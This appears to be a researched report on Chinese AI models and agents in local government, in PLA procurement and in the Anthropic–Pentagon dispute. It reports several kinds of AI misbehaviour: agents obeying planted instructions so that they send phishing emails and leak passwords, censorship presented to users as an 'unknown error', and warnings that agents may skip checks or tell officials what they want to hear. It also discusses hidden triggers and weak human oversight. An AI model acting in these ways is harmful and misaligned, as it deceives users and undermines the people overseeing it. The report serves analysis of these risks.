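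*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an actual agent that ran on Kimi K2.5, hosted by Moonshot. Its replies repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" when it tried to write about Hong Kong politics or bias in language models. The owner of such an agent could easily mistake censorship for a technical fault. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their material. In a simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. This weakness makes them easier for anyone to take over, including the Chinese state, but it isn't evidence of loyalty to the Party.

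Other studies have tested the advice that models give. *Hawkish AI?* (Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan) asked models to respond to more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek was more inclined to escalate than GPT-4o, but so were Google's Gemini and a small Llama model, so the tendency doesn't follow nationality. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) showed that models judge the same policy differently depending on which state endorses it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was the most sensitive to Chinese and Russian endorsement of a security policy. Unrequested advocacy is closer to what critics of Chinese AI fear. CEPA, a think tank, cites an Estonian report in which DeepSeek answered a question about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, by adding that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

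None of these studies gave an agent a job in which the user and the Party wanted different things and then tracked what it did. Such a test could borrow the matched requests that Liu and colleagues used. Researchers would put a Chinese and an American model into the same harness and assign ordinary work, such as ranking suppliers when the best one is Taiwanese, or summarising 200 complaints to a county office when a few of them call for a protest. In some runs the names would refer to China and in others to an invented country. The researchers would record which files the agent opened, which complaints it left out, and whether it sent data anywhere the job didn't require. Repeating the test on the company's service and on a local copy would show whether any difference came from the service's filters or the model's weights. A clean result still couldn't rule out a loyalty that appears only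 in response to a rare trigger, because the testers would have to guess the trigger.

Cowen's claim about priorities needs a different test, since a model can obey the Party on every sensitive topic and still give advice the Party wouldn't give on everything else. Researchers could ask models questions in Chinese, such as whether a town should close a polluting factory that employs a third of its workers, and compare the advice with what Party bodies decided in similar real cases. If DeepSeek's recommendations were consistently closer to those of American models than to the Party's decisions, that would support Cowen's claim much better than the questionnaires do.

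## AI agents on Chinese government computers

Chinese officials already had language models on their computers when Cowen predicted in March 2025 that Manus would "roam CCP computers too". Shenzhen had begun offering DeepSeek's model to every district and department of the city government the month before, according to *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a briefing by the Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat for legislators about to visit the city. The city's Futian district introduced 70 "AI digital employees", which the press called AI civil servants. But Cowen's prediction was about agents, and much of what Chinese governments installed that year could only answer questions or draft text.

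### Assistants, workflows and agents

Shenzhen's public services app has a chat assistant called Shenxiaoi, which runs on DeepSeek and answers residents' questions about policies and procedures. It draws on more than 90,000 policy documents and 680,000 stored questions and answers, and in testing its answers were close to 90% accurate. A resident who gets a wrong answer may bring the wrong form to the counter, but the assistant can't issue or refuse a permit.

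Other systems follow a fixed workflow, in which programmers decide the steps in advance. A neighbourhood office in Shanghai's Yangpu district combines residents' age, occupation, household registration and family details into profiles and compares them with the conditions in government policies. When a resident turns 60, the system offers them a senior citizen's card and a link to apply. The office calls this an agent in its entry for *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a study of agents in Chinese government by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and Peking University. As the office describes it, though, the system mostly matches people to rules and takes no further action until the resident confirms.

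An agent chooses at least some of the steps itself. In a government office, an agent with an official's permissions could check an application and start the approval. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, thinks agents may do this within set rules.

### Futian's 70 accounts

Futian built its first government model in July 2023 on Pangu, Huawei's family of models. It connected DeepSeek in February 2025 and introduced the 70 digital employees at about the same time. According to the Hong Kong briefing, these were 70 accounts, so they weren't necessarily separate AI systems. The digital employees covered 240 kinds of work, including official documents, public services, emergency management and attracting investors.

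Shenzhen's Futian district used DeepSeek's full-size R1 model on Chinese-made hardware, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (2025). This suggests that the district ran its own copy of the open weights. If so, DeepSeek could neither read the officials' requests nor switch the system off. Futian had also shown that it could replace a model when a better one appeared.

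One assistant corrected the format of official documents. The district claimed that over 95% of the corrections were accurate and that the assistant cut review time by 90%. Another turned interview records into first drafts of enforcement documents. A third assigned tasks across departments, reportedly 80% more efficiently, and the share of tasks finished on time rose by 25%. A fourth helped officials screen companies they might attract to Futian.

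Most of these were assistants or fixed workflows. The one that assigned tasks came closest to being an agent, because it changed what other people had to do. Futian district reported these results itself, and the briefing doesn't explain how it measured them. The most impressive figure is for formatting, which is easy to check. It doesn't measure how often a draft enforcement document misstated what a witness had said.

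Futian had issued rules for such systems in September 2024, reportedly the first in China. Under these rules, an AI digital employee can assist but can't make decisions, and its output takes effect only after a "human guardian" confirms it. Gao Zeng, deputy head of the district's digital services bureau, told Human Resources Online that the guardian "assumes full responsibility" for what the system does.

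What appears to be an earlier draft of the rules called the systems "robot employees". When the district invited comments on that draft, a Mr Liu asked what would happen if a robot got out of control and hurt somebody. Futian's human resources bureau said in a published reply that the rules would confine the robots to preset tasks, require monitoring for abnormal behaviour and provide for an emergency stop or a safe mode. The department using a robot would also have to assess it regularly and decide whether to keep it. On paper, Futian's officials could therefore instruct, observe, stop and replace their assistants.

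The value of the guardian's approval depends on how carefully the guardian reads, and there can be a lot to read. Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court has used its own specialised model since June 2024. By March 2025 the system had helped judges read 170,000 case files and draft 160,000 judicial documents. Judges must review, amend and decide at every stage. The court reports that cases closed 38 days sooner on average and that the appeal rate fell by 24%, which is at least consistent with careful review. But the briefing has no figure for how often judges rejected or substantially rewrote a draft.

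### The "Government Claws"

Futian released a second version on 6 March 2026, almost a year after Cowen's post. Wei (2026), in *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0*, describes it as a move from a question-and-answer assistant to agents that divide a task into parts, schedule the work and correct their own mistakes. The district nicknamed them "Government Claws" and first tried them at community service centres.

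When a business applies to change the hygiene licence for its premises at a service centre near the Hong Kong border, an AI agent downloads and checks the seven required documents, including identity papers and existing permits. It then writes a report with a recommended conclusion for a member of staff. This takes minutes, whereas a manual check could take up to a working day. Given a single command, the agents can also write a report that analyses thousands of complaints about cosmetic clinics, looks for the causes and compares how other large cities deal with them. Researchers used to spend between two weeks and a month on such a report.

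These are agents in Cowen's sense, since they fetch files and choose their own steps. In the permit case, however, the agent only makes a recommendation, and the official decides whether to approve the permit. That limit is sensible for a trial, but it is less reassuring if the official has 40 recommendations to review in a morning and the agent is nearly always right, because the official will soon stop opening the seven documents.

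The agents also keep a memory of earlier work and can improve with use. An agent that its guardian found reliable in March may therefore behave somewhat differently in September, even if nobody has updated it.

The developer is Shenzhen Kuakua Jingling Technology, called Aquaintelling in some English-language reports. Its harness, DinTal Claw, gives the model nine basic tools, and the company claims that having so few makes the agents easier to control and audit. Neither Wei nor China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) names the new version's model, although both mention that its 2025 predecessor used DeepSeek.

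Kuakua Jingling has since found a customer outside Shenzhen, the government service centre of Shanghai's Qingpu district (2026). On 31 August 2026 it signed a 2.496 million yuan (about $360,000) contract to build an "intelligent application" for government work. The company has three months to launch it and another month for a trial run, and must install it in an environment that the district chooses. If the company's own technical failings prevent the software from meeting the district's needs, the district can cancel and claim 30% of the price. The contract doesn't specify a model or state that the application is an agent. The supplier's address, room 207G in a start-up park in Futian, suggests that it is a small company, so Cowen was probably right that small developers would get their software onto state computers, although he picked a different developer.

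### Beyond Shenzhen

*China welcomes its new ‘AI civil servants’, but not everyone is happy* (Cai, 2025) describes local governments across China rushing to adopt DeepSeek. In Longgang, another Shenzhen district, DeepSeek-R1 was available to more than 20,000 civil servants by early February 2025, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Longgang later launched a platform on which officials can build agents for their own work, according to CAICT and Peking University.

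Their study includes the broadest collection of examples, 32 systems from at least 19 of China's provinces and province-level cities and regions. CAICT and a partner company invited submissions and chose cases that seemed innovative and effective, so the collection doesn't show how many government bodies use such models. Judging by their titles, about two-thirds are assistants that answer the public's questions or help people apply for things. The study also cites an estimate that government accounted for 14% of agent applications across all industries in 2024, but this doesn't show how many offices had one.

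Several companies that sell these systems, including Alipay, helped with the study, which concludes that government agents are at an early stage, with many scattered trials and little use at scale. The conclusion is fairly credible because the vendors would have preferred the opposite.

Some of the 32 systems do affect how the state uses its power. In a development zone in Beijing, 11 specialised agents help enforcement officers analyse evidence, choose penalties and write case documents. The local enforcement bureau claims that assessing a lead now takes five seconds instead of three hours.

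The Chongqing city government uses models to check on its own officials. One system reads the records of how they handled incidents and flags replies that missed the point or work left unfinished. Talkweb, the company that submitted the case, describes this as a shift from governing incidents to governing those who govern. It reports that repeat complaints fell by 40%, but doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of officials knowing their records would be checked. If the model's assessments influence appraisals, officials have a reason to write what it rates highly, and they may adjust their work to it even though nobody gave it authority over them.

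Guangdong's provincial office platform comes closer to the Party's own work. Its assistant helps officials draft documents, make slides and research policy, and the province claims it has reduced the time spent on grassroots Party affairs. This is evidence that a language model helps with Party work on a government system, but not that an agent acts there unsupervised, since the tasks described are mainly answering questions, writing and checking.

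### National guidance and its limits

In August 2025 China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, published its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, which aims to bring AI into most of the economy and public administration. It called for AI in government to advance in a safe, steady and orderly way. That October, the internet regulator (CAC) and the economic planning body (NDRC) jointly issued more specific guidelines on deploying large models in government, covering public services, social governance, office work and decision support. The guidelines also encourage officials to explore agents. The CAC, which later investigated DeepSeek, and the NDRC, which announced the order against the Manus sale, had therefore both endorsed agents in government, at least as experiments.

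CAICT and Peking University make more detailed recommendations, though these have no legal force. They want a shared platform with common components, because departments keep building the same things separately, and the results are incompatible. They consider ordinary subscription services suitable only for work that involves no state secrets, work secrets or sensitive information. They also want the law to define agents as aids to administrative decisions, with humans ultimately responsible, and propose the principle that whoever uses an agent is responsible for it. At the end of 2025 they still saw gaps in the law on who is liable when an agent makes a mistake: the developer, the data supplier, the department that runs the agent or the official who approved the result.

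The study also describes an obstacle that matters a good deal for Cowen's prediction. Chinese government networks are physically separated, and most government agents run on the public-facing side. Household registration and property records often sit on an internal network that the agent can't reach, so even when it can identify the record it needs, a person has to look it up. Futian's agents run on the government's external network, according to China Daily. Such an agent can work on a state computer, but it can hardly "roam". The separation also limits the damage if somebody takes control of the agent.

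Keeping a human responsible is harder than separating networks. The study warns that agents may eventually handle too many cases for manual review to be realistic, and that an agent rewarded for speed or satisfaction scores might skip checks or avoid complicated cases. It therefore recommends assessing how well officials review an agent's work, so that they don't sign without thinking.

The study also warns that an agent advising officials may learn from their reactions to leave out information that contradicts their expectations and to supply arguments they already like. Officials would then believe they had consulted the evidence when the advice largely repeated their own views. Cowen expected agents to pull the Party's decisions towards the outside information on which the models had trained, whereas the study warns that agents could reinforce whatever the person in charge already thinks.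 It gives no case in which this has happened.

### OpenClaw

Futian launched its agents during a national craze for OpenClaw, an open-source agent started by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw is a harness that runs on the user's own computer or a virtual machine and can work with models from different companies. Steinberger recommends models from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to Sacks's *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* (2026).

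Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen one Friday in March 2026 to have engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. Users called this "raising a lobster", after the program's logo. China's big cloud companies released their own versions, which gave them a commercial reason to encourage the trend.

Local governments also promoted OpenClaw. Longgang announced subsidies for communities of one-person companies and "lobster service zones" that would install OpenClaw for free. On 9 March, a high-tech district in Wuxi, near Shanghai, published 12 draft support measures worth up to 5 million yuan (about $727,000) for a single recipient.

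Two days later Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some staff had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, so that the software could be checked for security risks and possibly removed (Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026)). The version in The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), reports that the restriction also covered some employees' personal phones on the employer's network. According to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*, the restriction may also have applied to relatives of military personnel.

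Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify its report (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). But other authorities issued warnings in public. China's national cybersecurity response centre cautioned against uncritical use of OpenClaw, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines, and the central bank warned about AI in finance. The Tom's Hardware headline, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, is stronger than this evidence supports, since most of the notices Bloomberg described were warnings, though some employees faced outright bans.

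The way an agent works explains the warnings. To be useful, OpenClaw needs access to files, messages and passwords. If a clerk at a state bank installs it, the agent can reach much of what the clerk can, and may send some of it to whichever company runs the model. Somebody could also hide an instruction in an email, and the agent might obey it. The bank might not know about any of this, which is presumably why the notices asked staff to come forward.

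The table compares who could do what in Futian and on such a clerk's laptop. Several entries are inferences from where the software runs and who maintains it.

| Power | Futian's assistants, 2025 | Futian's agents, 2026 | OpenClaw on an employee's office laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Officials, within preset tasks | Officials; developer, through the harness | Employee; possibly anyone whose message the agent reads |
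| Observe | District | District; developer, if the district gives it access | Employee; company that runs the model |
| Stop | Department using the assistant | Department using the agent | Employee; employer, once it knows |
| Change | District and its contractors | Developer; the agent's stored experience also alters its behaviour | Employee; contributors to the open code, through updates |
| Replace | District, which had already added DeepSeek to its Pangu-based system | District | Employee |
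| Compel | Higher authorities, over the district | Higher authorities, over the district and developer | Central authorities, over the employer and employee |

With OpenClaw, the state risked losing control of agents on its own computers to its staff. It could order staff to remove the software, but the people giving the order didn't necessarily know where it was installed until staff reported it.

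### Why one state pulled in two directions

Beijing was promoting AI as well as urging caution, so this was not simply a dispute between a cautious central government and reckless local ones. The five-year plan released in early March, the same month as the warnings, reasserted China's goal of leading in AI by 2030, partly through the "AI+" initiative (Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026)). A district official who paid for OpenClaw projects could reasonably think they were following the plan.

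Different officials also answer for different results, and the districts and the cybersecurity centre each acted roughly as one would expect from their jobs. A district gains companies, investment and a reputation for innovation if local start-ups do well. Shenzhen already had a policy of spending up to 50 million yuan a year on opening public services and other fields to AI products. The cybersecurity centre gets no credit if a start-up in Wuxi succeeds, but it may get some of the blame if a bank's customer files leak.

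The subsidies and the notices also overlapped less than the headlines suggested. The subsidies were mainly for businesses and developers, while the notices concerned devices at agencies, banks and state companies. The authorities could, without contradiction, want a thousand people in Shenzhen to experiment with agents at home but not at the tax office. Similarly, industry contacts in Beijing told Sacks that regulators were watching how people used an earlier product, a phone with a built-in agent that several large apps had blocked, before deciding whether to intervene.

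Futian's own agents are the awkward case because they run in government offices. China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) described them on 9 March as equipped with OpenClaw. Xiao Yanghua, the developer's chief scientist, called them the first such agents in Chinese government that he knew of. Wei, writing after the warnings, relayed the claim that the company had developed the core architecture independently. The company had an obvious reason to stress its independence by then, but China Daily was still calling the system a localised OpenClaw on the same day. Without comparing the code, it's hard to know which description is more accurate.

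Under either description, Futian's agents differ from an agent on the clerk's laptop in ways that matter for security. The district commissioned them, knows where they run and has written rules for stopping them. These differences may explain why the trial could go ahead while other offices received warnings, although no official has given this reason.

### No sign of Manus

The agents in Futian support part of Cowen's prediction, but the evidence reviewed here doesn't show government use of Manus. *AI Agents in China* (Vogt 2025) discusses Manus and the Party's priorities at length but doesn't name a state body that runs it. Manus isn't in the titles of CAICT's 32 cases either, and the accounts of Futian and Longgang don't mention it. An individual official may have tried it from a private account, but that wouldn't amount to a government deployment.

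Butterfly Effect built Manus for customers abroad and later blocked users in mainland China, so its absence from Chinese government computers is not surprising. Vogt mistakenly describes it as a product made at first for the Chinese market. A Chinese ministry that wanted an agent had little reason to get around the block when it could put an open-weight model on its own network and hire a contractor for the rest. If Manus launches its planned Chinese version, it will have to compete for government work with firms like Kuakua Jingling, which already have government customers.

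## Chinese AI models in the People's Liberation Army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, answers to the Communist Party rather than to the government, so its computers fit Cowen's phrase "CCP computers" even better than Futian's do. Futian let journalists see its agents, but most of what outsiders know about AI in the PLA comes from requests for bids, patents and academic papers. A request shows what a unit wanted to buy, and a patent shows an idea that somebody thought worth protecting, but neither is evidence that an agent is in operation.

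### What PLA units have asked for

The PLA publishes unclassified requests for bids, partly to attract companies that haven't sold to the military before. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024 that related to AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes what the units wanted, including forecasts of social unrest, software that finds submarines in sonar data, translation of Ukrainian documents and a system for making deepfakes. Much of this doesn't involve language models, let alone agents, though one unit wanted a language model to gather information online for influencing people.

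Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting, and they found no request for a major weapons system. They caution that a request doesn't show whether anyone delivered a working product or whether the PLA adopted it. Outsiders can't easily check the examples, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers left out references to them as too sensitive.

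DeepSeek appears often in requests from 2025, after its R1 model made the company famous. McFaul and Bresnick give several examples in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025 a unit requested a DeepSeek-based system to translate, write documents, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based command system for a group of uncrewed vehicles, and a third was for one to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. McFaul and Bresnick favour limits on chip exports and wrote just before Congress discussed them, so they had a reason to pick alarming examples.

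It's hard to tell how common these requests are. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of requests for DeepSeek-based tools over six months. Reuters reviewed hundreds of tenders, patents and papers in October 2025 and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau estimate that the procurement platform carries about 25,000 notices of all kinds every day, so even several dozen would be a tiny share of what the PLA buys.

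The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China added examples from 2024 to 2026 in a joint report that November. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), these include an October 2024 request to run GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Zhipu, on a military office network. Another is a January 2026 request for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. A unit with such servers could switch models if one proved unsatisfactory, which is roughly the protection Wei and Shu recommend for militaries.

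The closest thing to an agent in these requests is part of a cyber range, a set of practice computers that trainees attack and defend. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a range that would integrate "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". To break into a practice network, a model would have to act as an agent, scanning machines, running tools and reacting to the results. The House committees cite a notice dated 10 July that uses the same two phrases. Perhaps the first purchase failed and the unit tried again, or perhaps a second unit copied the wording. If the same unit tried again, both notices describe one system, and counting notices would overstate the number of systems.

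The committees didn't identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that the PLA had likely procured generative AI for intelligence purposes, and that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely adapted foreign and Chinese language models.

The most visible finished product is the P60, a military vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. Reuters reports that the vehicle is powered by DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. It's unclear what the language model does in the P60. Steering at that speed probably needs faster, more specialised software, so DeepSeek may only interpret orders or plan routes. Norinco and DeepSeek didn't answer Reuters' questions.

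### The companies in between

Contract awards are better evidence than requests, because they show that the PLA at least chose a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related awards made to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 awards with a published price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000.

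The largest suppliers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates, which won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, which won 90. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies, but their contracts were worth much less on average (about $170,000, compared with $747,000). McFaul and colleagues classified companies using the companies' own descriptions of themselves, and expect that many of the 243 have informal or hidden ties to the state. Their data exclude classified purchases and end just before R1's release.

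The most successful of these companies was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. It used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, which makes speech recognition software and language models. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. A company with close ties to a model's maker can therefore sell directly to the PLA.

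DeepSeek's models seem to reach the PLA mostly through other companies. Cheung and Lau found that private firms won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company eligible for classified work. Its systems run mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. Nothing in their account of 100 Trust suggests that DeepSeek took part in the company's military work, and 100 Trust wouldn't have needed DeepSeek's help to install a model that anyone can download.

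### Sixteen chips for two models

A request from May 2025 shows how a PLA unit could use commercial models without involving their makers. A PLA research laboratory wanted sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for work with DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, according to McFaul and Bresnick. The work involved modeling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, presumably how aircraft, ships or other objects appear to radar and heat sensors. McFaul and Bresnick don't explain what a language model would contribute, but it might write simulation code or search technical papers.

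The numbers in the models' names are their sizes in billions of weights. DeepSeek-70B is probably one of the smaller versions of R1 based on Meta's Llama. If so, the laboratory wanted to use American chips to run a model that an American company had pretrained.

Sixteen H100 chips are far more than the laboratory needed just to run the two models. At the usual two bytes per weight, DeepSeek-70B needs about 140 gigabytes of memory and the smaller model 64, so three standard H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, could hold both. But retraining all of DeepSeek-70B's weights by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280. The laboratory may therefore have planned to retrain DeepSeek-70B on its own data, though it could also have wanted to serve many users or run large simulations.

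The supplier is unknown because this was a request, not an award. The United States has banned the export of H100s to China since 2022, so a supplier would have needed smuggled chips, old stock or a reseller. Nvidia told Reuters that it can't track individual resales and that small quantities of old chips raise no national security concern. DeepSeek and Alibaba had already published the weights, so the project could have gone ahead without either company knowing about it.

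For 100 Trust, the supplier and the usual hardware are known, but the exact task is not. It's hard to be sure that a particular DeepSeek-based tool works, or that anyone uses it, without a complete record from the request to the finished system.

Chinese hardware hasn't replaced Nvidia's in military research either. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with close defence ties that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips. Over the same two years or so, these institutions filed 15 AI-related patents that mentioned Huawei's Ascend.

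### Did DeepSeek help the military itself?

In June 2025 an unnamed senior US State Department official claimed that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*. The official said this went "above and beyond open-source access", which would only let the PLA download the company's published models. The official alleged that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions and shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official also accused it of trying to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around US limits on chip exports.

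The only evidence the official described for the military claim was that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and other parts of China's defence industry. Reuters couldn't verify those records. Even if the number is right, contractors could mention DeepSeek that often without contacting the company. The claim about technology services would be much more serious if true, because DeepSeek's engineers could have installed, retrained or repaired models for the PLA. But the official didn't name an institution or describe a service.

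DeepSeek didn't respond to Reuters' questions about its privacy practices or its chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries didn't comment. In October 2025 a State Department spokesperson officially repeated the accusation in almost the same words, but Reuters' report included no new evidence. The US government may know more than it can publish. It also competes with China in AI, and as of June it hadn't put DeepSeek on a trade blacklist.

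The accusation is plausible, since Chinese law gives intelligence agencies a way to demand such help, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

The House committees report that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company, but they don't report what the visitors discussed. The unit could have been asking technical questions as a customer or giving instructions. The committees aren't neutral either, since they want Washington to support American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models. Still, repeated visits to a model's maker are better evidence of the maker's involvement than mentions of its name in tenders.

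### What military writers say about command

Chinese military writers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Cheung and Lau summarise several of these writers' 2025 papers. One, from the National University of Defense Technology, claims that DeepSeek's design cuts training energy by about 40% compared with GPT-4-class models without losing accuracy. Another puts DeepSeek at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, which would help it run on drones. That comparison relies on a guess because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

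Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. In Cheung and Lau's account, the "more compact" V3 suits these vehicles better, but it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The full versions of R1 and V3 are the same size, so the researchers may have had a smaller version in mind. Other evaluations found that DeepSeek's response times varied and that its results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, but the samples in those evaluations were too small to support firm conclusions.

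Even institutions that support DeepSeek want oversight that preserves human authority. Some analysts worry that officers won't be able to tell why a model recommended an attack, which would make it harder to hold anyone accountable for the attack. Others fear that enemies could manipulate a model whose code is partly public. In response, supporters propose verification, watermarks and multifactor authentication. These could help show who used a model or whether someone tampered with it, but they wouldn't help an officer judge whether its advice is good.

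Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons. Yet Reuters saw about two dozen tenders and patents for drones that would recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the Georgetown researchers warn too much automation could escalate a conflict.

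Under the Party's system for controlling the PLA, a commander shares authority with a political commissar, and the unit's Party committee decides major questions. The writers Cheung and Lau describe are more concerned with people losing authority to software than with how a commissar or Party committee should supervise it. When they raise politics, they mostly praise DeepSeek for advancing what Beijing calls "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology.

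That leaves out a problem that Cowen's question raises. The Party's army could run a Chinese model on Chinese chips and still let it make most of the decisions. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. But those same officers are supposed to notice when the software is wrong, and they may not have long to do so. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters couldn't verify this. If it's true, the commander and the commissar would see only the few plans the system ranked highest and have little idea what it had rejected.

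### Control of a model on an isolated network

Isolation matters to the PLA because a model can leak what users tell it. Reuters' *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, a July 2026 review of more than 80 papers and patents, describes a solution proposed by researchers from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing. They considered outside companies' models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The new model was to run entirely inside military networks, where OpenAI can't observe or stop it. Its use of OpenAI's output gives some support to Cowen's idea that the Party would rely on knowledge from outside, although a model's ability to summarise code is unlikely to change anyone's political views.

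The table shows who would have each power over an agent that a contractor builds on an open-weight model and installs on an isolated military network. Its entries follow from where the weights and the harness are located, and don't describe a particular PLA system.

| Power | Who would hold it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Officers in the unit; contractor, through the harness | What the maker trained into the weights |
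| Observe | Unit and its network staff; contractor, if the unit gives it access | Logs show what the agent did, but often not why |
| Stop | Unit and its superiors | A copy on a drone that has lost contact |
| Change | Unit's engineers or contractor | Skill, chips and suitable training data |
| Replace | Unit, with another model it can obtain | Hardware and the work of retuning the harness |
| Compel | Party and military leaders, over the unit; Chinese state, over the contractor and maker | The maker can't reach the copy |

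As with any open-weight copy, whoever runs the model would hold nearly all the practical power over it. The main exception is drones, which jamming can cut off from their base. Military writers value small models partly because they can still run on a drone when this happens, but the unit then can't observe the agent or tell it to stop. The only remaining limits are those somebody built in before take-off.

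Repairs would be harder than on an ordinary network. Suppose a planning agent keeps assigning too many weapons to minor targets. The unit's staff can rewrite its instructions, and a contractor with clearance can add a check to the harness. If neither works, they can retrain the model on better examples, though this may create new errors elsewhere. DeepSeek knows most about how it trained the model, but it wouldn't have the logs and may not even know that the agent exists. To get its help, the PLA would have to send it examples or let its engineers in, which is why the allegation about technology services matters.

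The unit could also wait for a better model. Someone would have to download the new weights, check them, carry them into the isolated network and test the whole agent again. The PLA doesn't need the maker's cooperation for this as long as the maker keeps publishing weights.

That may soon change. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their recent models. These changes followed a Chinese government proposal to ban the export of AI tools that could attack infrastructure or military targets. A PLA unit that wants "intelligent penetration" for its cyber range would get less from the public versions of these models, and it couldn't download the full new Qwen at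 all. It would have to ask the companies for what they hold back. The companies would then know they had a military customer, and the state could order them to supply the unit.

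## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a company's model on military networks

The best public evidence of how a company's model runs on military computers comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. The dispute is a good test of how much control a maker loses when its model runs on someone else's computers, and how much of that control a contract can restore. It can't show whether a small company like Butterfly Effect would keep control of its agent, because Anthropic has thousands of employees and could afford to sue its own government in 2026.

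### How Claude reached classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Late that year Anthropic put it on a platform with a cloud security level up to "secret", run by Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. Scientific American reports that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model inside classified systems.

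In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic supplied only the models, which staff used through its partners' platforms. According to an August 2026 order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

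Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. By January 2026 their usage policy allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

### "All lawful uses"

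In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

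Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. He didn't think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

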